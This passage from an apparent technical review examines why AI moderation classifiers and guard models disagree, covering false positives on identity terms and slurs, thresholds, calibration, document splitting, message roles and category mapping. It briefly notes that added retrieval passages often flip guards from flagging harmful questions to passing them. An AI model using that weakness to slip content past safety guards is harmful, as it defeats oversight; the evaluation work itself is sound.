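Disagreements about hate are better evidence of model quality than disagreements about violence, because the written definitions of hate are more alike. Under the policies of OpenAI, Meta and Google, naming a group isn't enough reason to flag text. If two of their classifiers disagree about "All Muslims are great people", one of them is probably wrong. The evidence is still imperfect, because Perspective scores rudeness rather than hate and most policies are unclear about quoted slurs.

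### Positive sentences about 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. The systems were OpenAI's current moderation endpoint, Mistral's moderation endpoint, Perspective, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

Each sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and makes a statement about it, sometimes with an extra phrase at the end. Most of the statements are hateful, but 318,750 are positive ("All [group] are great people") and 60,000 are neutral ("Some [group] are okay"). The researchers don't report each system's results for the neutral sentences.

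For the positive sentences without slurs, they report what they call false-positive rates, but the figures are average scores between 0 and 1. An average score doesn't give the share of sentences flagged, though it does limit it. If the average is m and the cut-off is t, then

share flagged ≤ m / t,

because a larger share would push the average above m. Fasching and Lelkes inferred cut-offs of 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral's endpoint. Perspective has no fixed cut-off, so the table uses 0.7 as an example.

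| System | Average score | Cut-off | Highest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | below 0.02 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Mistral's endpoint | about 0.1 | 0.629 | 16% |
| Perspective | about 0.1 | 0.7 | 14% |

The four general-purpose models also averaged below 0.02. They gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

Some of the high scores are reasonable. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03 and 0.02. "All KKK members are great people" is positive but not benign, and OpenAI's own policy covers text that promotes hate, so its low score may be the mistake. Perspective's highest reported average, 0.596, was for praise of "stupid people", a phrase that is itself insulting.

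Mistral's endpoint also averaged more than 0.1 on positive sentences about blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans, and Perspective gave them similar scores. These scores are harder to defend, even if few of the sentences reached the cut-off.

### Positive sentences that contain a slur

The systems differed far more when the group's name was a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's endpoint. The average across all seven systems was 0.616 for the most severe anti-Black slur and 0.526 for antisemitic slurs, but below 0.035 for "commies".

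Every system, including OpenAI's endpoint, averaged at least 0.81 on hateful sentences containing the severe slur. The endpoint was therefore responding mainly to what the sentence said about the group, whereas Claude gave high scores whether or not the sentence was hateful.

Which response is better depends on whether the sentence is benign, and Fasching and Lelkes are inconsistent on that. They describe the positive sentences as a test of pejorative terms in non-hateful contexts, but later call those with slurs implicit hate speech. The second description seems more accurate, because a speaker who calls a group by a slur and then praises it is still using the slur, unlike a teacher who quotes it. OpenAI's low scores could therefore be misses, and scores on these sentences don't predict how any of the seven systems would treat the worksheet.

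The four general-purpose models all received the same short prompt, which didn't define hate speech, so different written policies can't explain their disagreements. The prompt's wording probably mattered little. In a preliminary test with ten prompts and 1,000 potentially harmful sentences, each model's scores were consistent across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. Mistral Large's results are less reliable because it often refused to score sentences with slurs.

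The researchers had no human judgements of their sentences to compare with the scores, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that they are now making that comparison.

### Five commercial APIs

Hartmann and colleagues used human-labelled texts for most of their tests. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation service. Their OpenAI results are therefore for an older model than the one Fasching and Lelkes tested.

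The table shows false-positive rates on four collections. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, Civil Comments contains longer online comments, and SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Collection | OpenAI | Perspective | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 5.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% | 39.1% |
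| Civil Comments | 17.1% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 20.4% | 58.4% |
| HateXplain | 41.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 61.2% | 76.8% |
| SBIC | 9.0% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 32.0% | 50.3% |

Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the non-hateful statements in ToxiGen, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. It missed only 20.9% of the hateful statements in Civil Comments, but that collection comes from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

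All five APIs wrongly flagged at least two in five of the benign HateXplain posts. Some of those posts were probably rude without being hateful, since words such as "loser" and "coward" contributed strongly to the flags. Perspective could correctly label such a post toxic, even though the label counts as an error in this table.

#### Swapping one word

To measure the effect of identity terms directly, Hartmann and colleagues changed one word in a sentence and left the rest alone. For each pair, they calculated

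gap = score with the majority group's word − score with the minority group's word.

A negative gap means the minority group's word raised the score. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five APIs and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, a gap of −0.06. The researchers made this comparison for 34 minority-group terms, using about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

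Terms for LGBT people had negative gaps with every API in both sets of sentences. The average gap was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, so the association depends on the word as well as the group. Amazon had the largest negative gaps overall, for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's endpoint had the smallest. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score.

The gaps were larger in non-hateful sentences. In a hateful sentence, the other words may already put the score near its maximum, leaving little room for an identity term to raise it. A gap doesn't necessarily mean the verdict changed, because both scores can fall on the same side of the threshold.

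#### Which words raised the score

The researchers then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score. It hides different combinations of words, checks how the score changes, and averages each word's effect over the combinations.

Suppose a text has two words, A and B. It scores 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible and 0.7 with both visible. Revealing A adds 0.4 when B is hidden and 0.5 when B is visible, so A contributes the average, 0.45. By the same calculation, B contributes 0.15. Together they account for the full increase from 0.1 to 0.7.

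Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the APIs had misclassified. Among the benign ToxiGen statements that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, the words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Perspective, these words included "terrorist", "queer", "black" and an anti-Black slur.

This is good evidence that identity terms contributed to the errors, but it doesn't show how often such terms cause errors. The researchers didn't apply SHAP to the sentences that the API correctly passed, and "gay" could have raised the score just as much in thousands of those.

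The word lists also suggest that Google's high rates may come from the categories the researchers counted. They used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant, and their list for Google includes topics such as Finance, Health, and Religion & Belief. The words behind the service's wrong flags included "tax", which suggests finance rather than hate.

If those topic scores counted, they could explain some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jews as hateful, although only 200 were. Statements about disability, which would score highly for Health, also had a very high false-positive rate.

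Google's service had high error rates on text about Muslims, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" barely changed its scores. This puzzled the researchers, but topic scores could also explain it, because both words would score highly for Religion & Belief.

#### Counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Finally, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain and classified each one by type. The table gives the shares for the most relevant types. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use in a non-hateful way, often to express solidarity.

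| Kind of text | OpenAI | Perspective | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 15% | 6% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| Description of a hateful subject | 12% | 16% | 16% | 9% | 35% |
| Counterspeech | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 10% | 0% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Other non-hateful use of a slur | 13% | 23% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Hateful after all | 10% | 13% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

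These figures are shares of each API's errors, so they don't show how likely an API is to flag counterspeech. Counterspeech makes up 9% of the errors for both Perspective and Google, but Google made many more errors, so it probably flagged at least twice as much counterspeech as Perspective. None of Perspective's errors involved reclaimed slurs, but that isn't very reassuring because 23% involved other non-hateful uses of slurs.

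The category most like news reports and history lessons is descriptions of hateful subjects, which account for a sizeable share of every API's errors. But the texts are short posts and statements, so the shares may differ for full articles or worksheets.

The last row of the table covers texts that the researchers considered hateful, contrary to the original labels, so the API may have been right about them.

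### Template sentences and the ratio to the average

Proebsting and colleagues used the same collection of template sentences as Hartmann and colleagues. Each template, such as "hug gay" or "hug male", is repeated with different identity terms. For each system, the researchers calculated

ratio = false-positive rate for one group / false-positive rate for all the texts.

A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags text about the group at twice its average rate. The table shows the ratios for the three systems that return flags.

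| Group | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| White | 0 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Non-white | 0 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Men | 0 | 0.16 | 1.91 |
| Women | 0 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Christian | 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Non-Christian | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Disability | 0 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

A system with a lower ratio can still wrongly flag more sentences with LGBT terms. Suppose one system wrongly flags 1% of all benign sentences and 3.59% of those with LGBT terms, for a ratio of 3.59. Another wrongly flags 20% of all benign sentences and 18% of those with LGBT terms, for a ratio of 0.9. The second system has the lower ratio but wrongly flags about five times as many sentences with LGBT terms.

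The ratios show where each system's errors are concentrated. LGBT terms appear in 15,140 of the roughly 77,000 template sentences, or about 20%. Multiplying that share by 3.59, OpenAI's ratio for these terms, shows that they appear in about 70% of the sentences its endpoint wrongly flagged.

The raised ratio for straight people suggests that an association between LGBT people and hate isn't the only cause. "Heterosexual" and "homosexual" both often appear in text about sex. Across their collections, Proebsting and colleagues found that text about straight people and text about LGBT people were both more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged for sexual content. If the template flags came from that category, they were errors under OpenAI's definition, which covers only text meant to arouse or to promote sexual services.

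OpenAI trained its model on similar templates, which may partly explain its zeros for most other groups. In the study's collections of online comments and tweets, the endpoint's ratio for non-Christian religions was 2.19, compared with 0.10 on the templates. The comparison is loose because the comments differ in more than their identity terms, but it suggests that removing an association from short templates doesn't necessarily remove it from ordinary writing.

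### Who decides whether a slur is reclaimed

Reclaimed slurs are hard to label because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the targeted communities judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 for the slur against Black people to 0.21 for the one against women, far below the level researchers usually accept for reliable labels.

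*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used these posts to test OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and four general-purpose models, with Perspective as a baseline. No system reliably matched the community's judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. However, the annotators agreed so little that on most posts no single verdict could have matched them all.

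Chance and Chang also had to convert different outputs into one label. If Llama Guard flagged a post for any reason, they counted that as a derogatory label for the slur, even though the flag could have been for sexual content. They also describe requesting a written explanation from OpenAI's endpoint, but it returns only flags and scores, so their results for OpenAI are hard to interpret.

### Policies that forbid a slur in any context

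A developer could argue that flagging a quoted slur isn't an error if its policy bans the word regardless of who writes it or why. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* notes that people disagree about whether even mentioning certain slurs is acceptable, especially when a less offensive substitute is available. It also warns that exempting counterspeech could let through harmful text that takes the same form.

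This objection is a good reason not to count every flag on a slur as a mistake, but it doesn't apply to "gay", "Muslim" or "Chinese". None of the policies forbids those words, and Hartmann and colleagues found that they also contributed to wrong flags.

Few published policies are that strict, even for slurs. ShieldGemma's guideline names racial slurs, but Chance and Chang point out that it also permits positive references to a protected group, which leaves unclear whether it allows a sentence that uses a slur to praise a group. They argue that a reclaimed slur shouldn't violate Llama Guard 3's policy, because a group member who uses it that way isn't demeaning or dehumanising anyone.

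A blanket ban on slurs should also produce consistent flags. OpenAI's endpoint evidently doesn't apply one, since it gave low scores to the positive sentences with severe slurs in Fasching and Lelkes' study. Claude's high scores fit a ban better, but the prompt didn't contain one, so the tendency to score these sentences high came from the model's training.

Claude and Llama Guard don't seem to flag every slur in other text either. Proebsting and colleagues found that the odds of a wrong flag from either system were about 46% lower for benign texts tagged as containing a slur or slang term, after controlling for identity group, length and type of collection. This result is weak because they tagged such terms in only some of their collections, and the difference could come from the collections themselves.

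A more direct test would put the same slur in an insult, a reply that condemns the insult, and a history worksheet. A classifier that enforces a ban on the word should flag all three. If it flags the insult and the worksheet but passes the reply, such a ban can't explain the results.

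## Text length, input format and thresholds

Two researchers can get opposite verdicts from the same classifier on the same history worksheet if one uses a higher threshold, splits the worksheet into paragraphs, or submits it as a user's message rather than a chatbot's reply. These choices can create or hide disagreement between classifiers, even if the policies and training stay the same.

### Thresholds

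Perspective's users choose their own threshold, and Mendu and colleagues used 0.4 for web pages. A page that scores 0.55 counts as toxic at that threshold but would pass in a study that used 0.7, so reporting that Perspective flagged a page means little without the threshold.

OpenAI's endpoint applies its own thresholds, which differ by category. Proebsting and colleagues estimated them for an older OpenAI model by comparing scores with flags on more than 560,000 texts. The table shows most of their estimates.

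| Category | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.71 |
| Violence | 0.58 |
| Sexual content | 0.53 |
| Harassment | 0.44 |
| Hate | 0.40 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.28 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.12 |
| Threatening hate | 0.11 |

With these thresholds, a violence score of 0.50 doesn't trigger a flag, but a score of 0.20 for self-harm instructions does. A researcher who took the highest raw score and applied a single threshold of 0.5 would get both wrong. To make the categories comparable, the researchers calculated

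relative score = score / threshold for that category,

so that anything above 1 counts as flagged. The two scores in the example become 0.86 and 1.67.

The television audit by Mahomed and colleagues put the violence threshold at about 0.62, compared with 0.58 in the other study. OpenAI may have changed it between the two studies. A script with a violence score of 0.60 would pass at the higher threshold but not at the lower one.

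A threshold sweep compares classifiers at many thresholds instead of one. If two classifiers rank texts in the same order, they flag the same texts when their thresholds are set to produce equal flag rates. Any disagreement at equal flag rates must therefore come from differences in ranking.

Changing the thresholds can also reverse a comparison between two models. On Choi and colleagues' health prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught more of the harmful prompts than the first Llama Guard at their default settings, but fewer when both had the same false-positive rate.

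### One score from several policies

ShieldGemma's score depends only on how far the raw value for "Yes" is ahead of the one for "No". If that lead is d, the formula for the score simplifies to

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

A threshold of 0.5 flags a text when the logit for "Yes" exceeds the logit for "No", while a threshold of 0.9 requires a difference of about 2.2. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation for guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe".

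The simplest way to get a single verdict from ShieldGemma's four guidelines is to take the highest of the four scores, which flags the text if any guideline does. Suppose each guideline wrongly flags 2% of benign texts. The combined rate is 2% if all four flag the same texts and 8% if they never overlap. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

A study that ran only the dangerous content guideline could therefore report a much lower flag rate than one that ran all four, even with the same model and threshold. A threshold sweep can equalise the two rates, but the studies would still flag different texts. For example, a quoted slur that scores highly only under the hate speech guideline would not score highly in the first study, whatever the threshold.

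### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured calibration for nine guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard but not ShieldGemma. They left out the moderation APIs, whose scores aren't simply probabilities.

They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy:

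calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of verdicts × |accuracy − average confidence|).

For example, suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 28 of those (70%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

The table shows four guards' errors on user prompts. XSTest is a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and some harmful ones for contrast.

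| Guard model | OpenAI's 2022 test texts | XSTest | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| WildGuard | 33.8 | 5.0 | 14.4 |

WildGuard had the lowest average error, but its error on OpenAI's texts was almost seven times its error on XSTest. So a guard's 95% confidence can mean different things on different collections.

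Liu and colleagues conclude that the guards are overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%. However, the calibration measure counts a verdict as wrong whenever it conflicts with the reference label. If WildGuard confidently flags a text that breaks its own policy but not OpenAI's, the flag adds to its calibration error. Part of the 33.8 could therefore come from a difference in definitions.

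When most of a guard model's scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes few verdicts. A threshold sweep has to include extreme values such as 0.01 and 0.99 to distinguish between the model's confident verdicts.

Liu and colleagues also tested ways to correct the scores. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the raw values by a constant. If the raw value for "unsafe" is 3 higher than the one for "safe", the score is 0.95, and dividing by 2 lowers it to 0.82. The text stays above a threshold of 0.5 but drops below one of 0.9. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the texts, so it can't remove any disagreement that would remain after trying every threshold.

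Contextual calibration starts from the guard's verdict on a blank message and divides the probability of each label by its probability for the blank. If b is the probability that the guard gives to "unsafe" for a blank message, a text with probability p counts as unsafe when

p / b > (1 − p) / (1 − b),

which is the same as p > b. The method therefore moves the threshold from 0.5 to b.

The guards had very different values of b. For a single space, the probability of "unsafe" was 24.5% from the first Llama Guard, 9.5% from Llama Guard 3 and 0.5% from WildGuard. It was 70.6% from NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which therefore flags a blank message at the usual threshold of 0.5.

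Contextual calibration slightly reduced the average error on prompts for most guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1. On OpenAI's texts, WildGuard's error rose from 33.8 to 58.7. A threshold of 0.5% probably made WildGuard flag many texts that OpenAI had labelled benign.

### Cutting a document into pieces

Researchers can submit a long document whole or in pieces. Mendu and colleagues split web pages into 500-character pieces for Perspective, which would turn a 20,000-character document into 40 pieces. One high-scoring piece was enough to flag a page.

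Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign pieces, independently of each other. The chance that it flags at least one of n pieces is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 40 pieces this is 33%. The table also shows what happens if a document needs two flagged pieces to count.

| Pieces | Any flag counts | Two flags needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

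Wrong flags probably cluster in some documents rather than occurring independently, because the pieces of a crime report share a subject and a style. With 40 pieces per document and the same 1% rate, the share of benign documents flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if every piece of a flagged document gets a flag, to 40%, if no document gets more than one.

Requiring two flags reduces false positives but lets through a document with a single dangerous paragraph. Averaging the scores has a similar drawback. If one piece scores 0.90 and the other 39 each score 0.05, the average is only 0.07.

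A threshold sweep can lower the overall flag rate, but long documents will still be wrongly flagged more often than short ones. To bring the rate for 40-piece documents down to 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.025% of pieces. The rate for four-piece documents would then be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate for the longer ones. When comparing news reports with novels, researchers need to use documents of similar length or set a separate threshold for each length.

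### Submitting the whole text

Scoring a document whole avoids the repeated chances of a false flag that come with splitting it, but length can still change the score. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, tested Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint on questions joined to chatbots' answers. They report that Perspective's scores depended strongly on length and that adding text without harmful keywords tended to lower them. They give no figures for this effect.

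Perspective could score a one-line comment containing a slur higher than a long lesson containing the same slur. The lesson would then be less likely to be flagged, but a threat in a long letter would also be easier to miss.

Proebsting and colleagues looked at length from the other side, by asking what made systems wrongly flag benign text. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a text changes the odds of a flag while holding the other measured features constant. The coefficients for word count were 0.21 for OpenAI's endpoint, 0.19 for Claude and −0.50 for Llama Guard. To turn a coefficient into a change in the odds, one calculates

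odds multiplier = exp(coefficient).

An increase of one standard deviation in word count raised the odds of a wrong flag by about 23% for OpenAI's endpoint and 20% for Claude, but lowered them by about 39% for Llama Guard. The odds for OpenAI's endpoint therefore roughly doubled relative to Llama Guard's. Length alone can widen a gap between two classifiers, and could explain part of the gap that AlDahoul and colleagues found when they gave whole news articles to OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard.

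It is hard to estimate how large a part length plays. About 96% of the texts in the regression's source collections were comments, tweets and similar short messages, so the coefficients mainly describe differences among short texts. Longer texts also have more room for violence or sex, and the regression didn't control for subject, so OpenAI's endpoint may flag longer texts more often partly because they depict more of it.

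The regression for Perspective used scores rather than flags. One standard deviation of extra length raised Perspective's score on benign text by only 0.006. This doesn't contradict the dilution that Ji and colleagues describe, because they started from questions meant to provoke harmful answers. Benign text usually has a low score already, so extra length can't lower it much.

The blank-message test suggests one reason why Llama Guard might react differently. The first Llama Guard gives a blank message a 24.5% probability of being unsafe, so a very short text may start fairly close to the threshold, where a single word can change the verdict. When Liu and colleagues submitted only the word "unsafe", the probability was 81.8%. A longer synopsis gives the model more evidence that the text is harmless, but nobody has tested whether this explains the regression result.

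### User's message or chatbot's reply

Guard models trained on conversations take a document as either a user's message or a chatbot's reply. If the report of the station stabbing goes in as a reply, the researcher also has to choose the user's request, and a guard can base its score on that request instead of the reply. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests and replaced every reply with a single space. The table shows the average probability of "unsafe" that each guard gave these blank replies.

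| Guard model | After a safe request | After an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 37.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.1% | 83.6% |

A guard may need the request to interpret a short reply, since "Yes, two spoonfuls" is harmless after a question about sugar but alarming after one about poison. But a blank reply contains nothing to interpret, so the large difference shows that these guards partly rate the request even when the task is to rate the reply.

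The news report could therefore pass as an answer to "What happened at the station?" and fail as an answer to "How do I stab someone on a train?", though it is equally harmless in both cases. If a study uses a different invented request for each document, the requests add variation unrelated to the documents.

Joining the request and the reply into one text creates a similar problem for moderation APIs. Ji and colleagues did this with 140 provocative questions and answers from four chatbots. In the sexual content category, which had ten questions, OpenAI's endpoint flagged one pair with an answer from GPT-3.5 and two with answers from Vicuna, although people and two AI evaluators had judged all the pairs from both chatbots safe. The questions may have triggered the flags, which would then be reasonable for the text the endpoint received.

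A guard model's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the text. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60% to 91% across ten chatbots' replies to prompts designed to get round their safety training. Small samples or different shares of harmful replies could explain some of this range, but it is still a reason not to assume that accuracy on chatbots' replies carries over to text by journalists or novelists.

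### Added reference documents

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding harmless documents changes a guard model's verdict. It covers Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards.

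The researchers collected 1,569 safe questions from XSTest and a similar benchmark. Each guard judged every question twice, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. A search program chose passages relevant to the question, each at least 1,000 characters long.

On average, about 14% of the verdicts changed, and 33% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, with a range of 10% to 57% across the guards. For 1,000 safe questions, these averages imply that the passages caused about 46 new false flags and removed about 94, so false positives fell overall.

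Across 6,795 harmful questions, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from flagging the question to passing it. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational text with safety. This could also help a factual news report pass, although in their test the passages only surrounded the text being judged.

When the passages were added, Llama Guard 4 changed the fewest verdicts on safe questions but the most on harmful ones, at 24%. The study compares each guard with itself, so it doesn't show whether the passages made the guards agree more or less with each other.

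On harmful questions, a single passage produced many of the changes, and adding as many as nine more had only a modest effect, so length was probably not the main cause. But with eight passages, most inputs were too long for Llama Guard 2, so a researcher with a long document may have to split it for one guard and not for another.

She and her colleagues also tested guards on chatbots' replies, adding the passages to the user's message and leaving the reply unchanged. They checked by hand 50 changed verdicts on replies to safe questions, ten per guard, and found that 62% had gone from right to wrong. Ten verdicts per guard are too few to rank the guards.

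In tests with harmful questions, telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards on users' messages and for all five on replies. But for four of the five on users' messages, it increased the share of changes that were for the worse.

### Matching the conditions

Researchers could remove some of these differences by giving every classifier the same pieces of text and combining the results by the same rule. For guard models, they could also assign the text the same role and put the same request before it. In AlDahoul and colleagues' comparison on news, the inputs differed because only Llama Guard received an extra instruction with each article.

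Perspective is designed for comments and Llama Guard for conversations, so no single format suits every system equally well. The best compromise is probably to run each guard model twice, once with the document as a user's message and once with it as a reply to a neutral request. If the verdict changes with the role, the researcher can report that instead of choosing one result.

Guards can disagree even when their input format is matched. She and colleagues gave all five guards the same questions, nearly identical prompts and the same list of 16 unsafe categories, which replaced Meta's usual policy. The two GPT-oss models still had the highest false-positive rates on safe questions and missed the fewest harmful ones. They may just have had a stricter threshold, in which case comparing the guards across a range of thresholds would remove much of the difference. The researchers recorded only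 "safe" or "unsafe", so their results can't separate a stricter threshold from a different ranking of the questions.

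## Separating different definitions from mistakes

Two classifiers given the same text in the same format can still disagree, either because their policies require different verdicts or because one of them made a mistake. Counting the disagreements doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

Suppose two classifiers each follow their own policy, and each policy has one correct verdict for every text, "flag" or "pass". A classifier makes an error when it departs from its own policy's verdict. If the policies require the same verdict, the classifiers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the policies require different verdicts, the classifiers disagree when both are right or both are wrong, because two wrong classifiers each give the verdict that the other's policy requires.

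Let d be the share of texts on which the policies differ, and a and b the two error rates. If the errors are independent and equally common on all texts, the chance that exactly one classifier is wrong is

x = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a),

and

disagreement rate = d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x.

If two classifiers' policies differ on 300 of 1,000 texts and each classifier is wrong 10% of the time, x is 0.18 and the texts divide as follows.

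| | Both right or both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policies require the same verdict | 574 agreements | 126 disagreements |
| Policies require different verdicts | 246 disagreements | 54 agreements |

The classifiers disagree on 246 + 126 = 372 texts, and about two-thirds of those disagreements fall where the policies differ. If the policies were identical and each classifier were independently wrong 24.7% of the time, they would also disagree on 372 texts, because 2 × 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.372, but every disagreement would come from a mistake by one of them. A researcher who knows only the disagreement rate can't tell these cases apart.

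The table also includes 54 texts on which the policies differ but the classifiers agree, because one of them makes an error. If both developers adopted the same policy and the error rates stayed at 10%, the classifiers would still disagree on 180 texts. A common policy would remove 192 of the 372 disagreements, or about half, even though two-thirds of the 372 are on texts where the policies differ.

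Real classifiers probably have trouble with some of the same texts, so their errors aren't independent. If the two classifiers in the example always made their errors on the same texts, they would disagree on 300 texts, all because their policies differ. If they never made errors on the same text, they would disagree on 380, including 240 (63%) on which the policies differ.

Some disagreements can't be clearly classified as either a difference in policy or a mistake. For example, the current definitions leave open whether a school lesson that quotes a slur counts as hate.

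If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards from the disagreement rate D:

d = (D − x) / (1 − 2x).

In the example, this gives (0.372 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.30, the correct value. The error rates must be measured against each classifier's own policy, but most studies measure them against a single set of reference labels.

### Matching categories

A common way to reduce policy differences is to translate every classifier's categories into one list. *LionGuard 2*, from Singapore's government technology agency, does this for seven moderation systems. Its list has six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. The table shows part of the translation.

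| Original category | Category in *LionGuard 2* |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: violence | Violence |
| OpenAI: threatening harassment | Violence |
| Llama Guard: violent crimes | Violence and misconduct |
| Llama Guard: defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard: specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections | None |

A flag doesn't count if its category has no counterpart in the other systems. For example, if Llama Guard flags a pharmacist's leaflet as specialised advice, the leaflet counts as passed. This removes a real difference in policy, but the results no longer describe what a company using Llama Guard would see.

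Merging categories can also make a policy difference look like a failure. Llama Guard has no category for insults, so its defamation category, which covers false statements about living people, is used instead. With this substitution, Llama Guard 4's F1 score for insults is 3.0% on RabakBench, a set of Singaporean texts, and 0.6% on the BeaverTails test set. OpenAI's endpoint, which has a harassment category, scores 50.5% and 39.2%. Most of that gap probably comes from using the defamation category for insults.

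The mapping for violence pairs categories that cover different content. The researchers' labelling instructions define violence as content "explicitly threatening, describing, or glorifying physical harm", so a neutral description of a fight counts as violence. Passing it counts as a miss for Llama Guard, although its own policy doesn't require a flag.

| F1 score for violence | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 4 |
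|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 57.7% | 25.6% |
| BeaverTails | 39.1% | 37.9% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 87.8% | 94.7% |

Llama Guard 4 does much worse than OpenAI's endpoint on RabakBench but not on SimpleSafetyTests or BeaverTails. SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe prompts, and the BeaverTails category covers incitement and helping others commit violence, so a facilitation trigger fits both sets better. Difficulty with Singaporean English or other local languages could also lower Llama Guard 4's score on RabakBench. But it beats OpenAI's endpoint on five of the seven other RabakBench categories that both systems score, so the different triggers are a more likely explanation.

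Even definitions of "hateful" cover different groups. The Singaporean instructions don't treat sexuality as a protected trait, so an attack on gay people counts as an insult, while OpenAI's definition of hate includes sexual orientation. OpenAI's endpoint could therefore flag such an attack as hate, correctly under its own definition, and still be marked wrong on the category in this comparison.

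Classifiers can share a list of categories but define them differently, as two Polish ones do with self-harm. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with five categories, including one for content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a competing classifier from the software company Billennium and reports adopting those five categories unchanged, but its working definition of self-harm also includes content that describes it. A memoir about self-harm could therefore meet *Baszta*'s definition but not *Bielik Guard*'s.

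*Safety-Flag* checked its conversion of test-set labels to "flag" or "do not flag" by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six test sets without seeing the converted labels. Their kappas with the converted labels were 0.89 and 0.87. This is good evidence that the conversion preserved the meaning of the original labels, but it doesn't show that the classifiers' policies require those verdicts.

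### Giving a classifier another policy

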